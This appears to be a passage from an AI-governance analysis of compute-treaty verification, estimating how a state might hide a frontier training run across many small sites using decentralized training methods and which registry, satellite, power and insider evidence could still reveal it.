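An operator can avoid a conspicuous building by dividing the hidden chips among many sites. Each site needs enough memory to train the whole model, which means at least 35 chips for a model with 200 billion parameters. If the state put 40 chips in each of 80 offices and warehouses, each site would draw about 40 kilowatts, too little to stand out in satellite images or grid records.

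The sites would have to exchange updates over ordinary lines. One set of updates is 400 gigabytes, which takes 53 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. If the sites exchanged updates after every training step, they would spend almost all their time waiting. Methods such as DiLoCo let them train for longer between exchanges. If each site processed a million tokens per step at 40% MFU, the 500 steps that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used in their DiLoCo test would take about ten hours. The transfers would then add only about a tenth to the running time.

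The arithmetic suggests that the plan is possible, but it does not show that the resulting model would be any good. The model in the DiLoCo test was a twenty-fifth of this size. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralized run by mid-2026 was about 0.1% of the scale of the most advanced ("frontier") models, and it used AI chips rather than consumer hardware. If a frontier run takes 10^27 FLOP, the decentralized run took about 10^24, a tenth of the example threshold. A verifier shouldn't rely on this gap for long, because companies also want to train across several sites and so have a reason to improve the methods.

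Dividing the run does not reduce the number of chips it needs. If distance cut the MFU from 40% to 20%, the state would need 6,400 chips instead of 3,200, and it would have to get them past the registry. It would also need deliveries, maintenance and trusted staff at 80 addresses. Dispersal weakens satellite and power evidence the most, but it increases the number of missing chips that registry checks could find and probably the number of people who might reveal the run.

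An AI chip registry would not cover phones and personal computers. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on them would take 5–10% of the world's supply, which no state could arrange secretly. If a frontier run takes 10^27 FLOP and the number of devices falls in proportion, a run at the example threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need 0.05–0.1%. That is still several million devices working together over slow connections, but consumer hardware is harder to dismiss under a treaty with a low threshold than under one that covers only the largest models.
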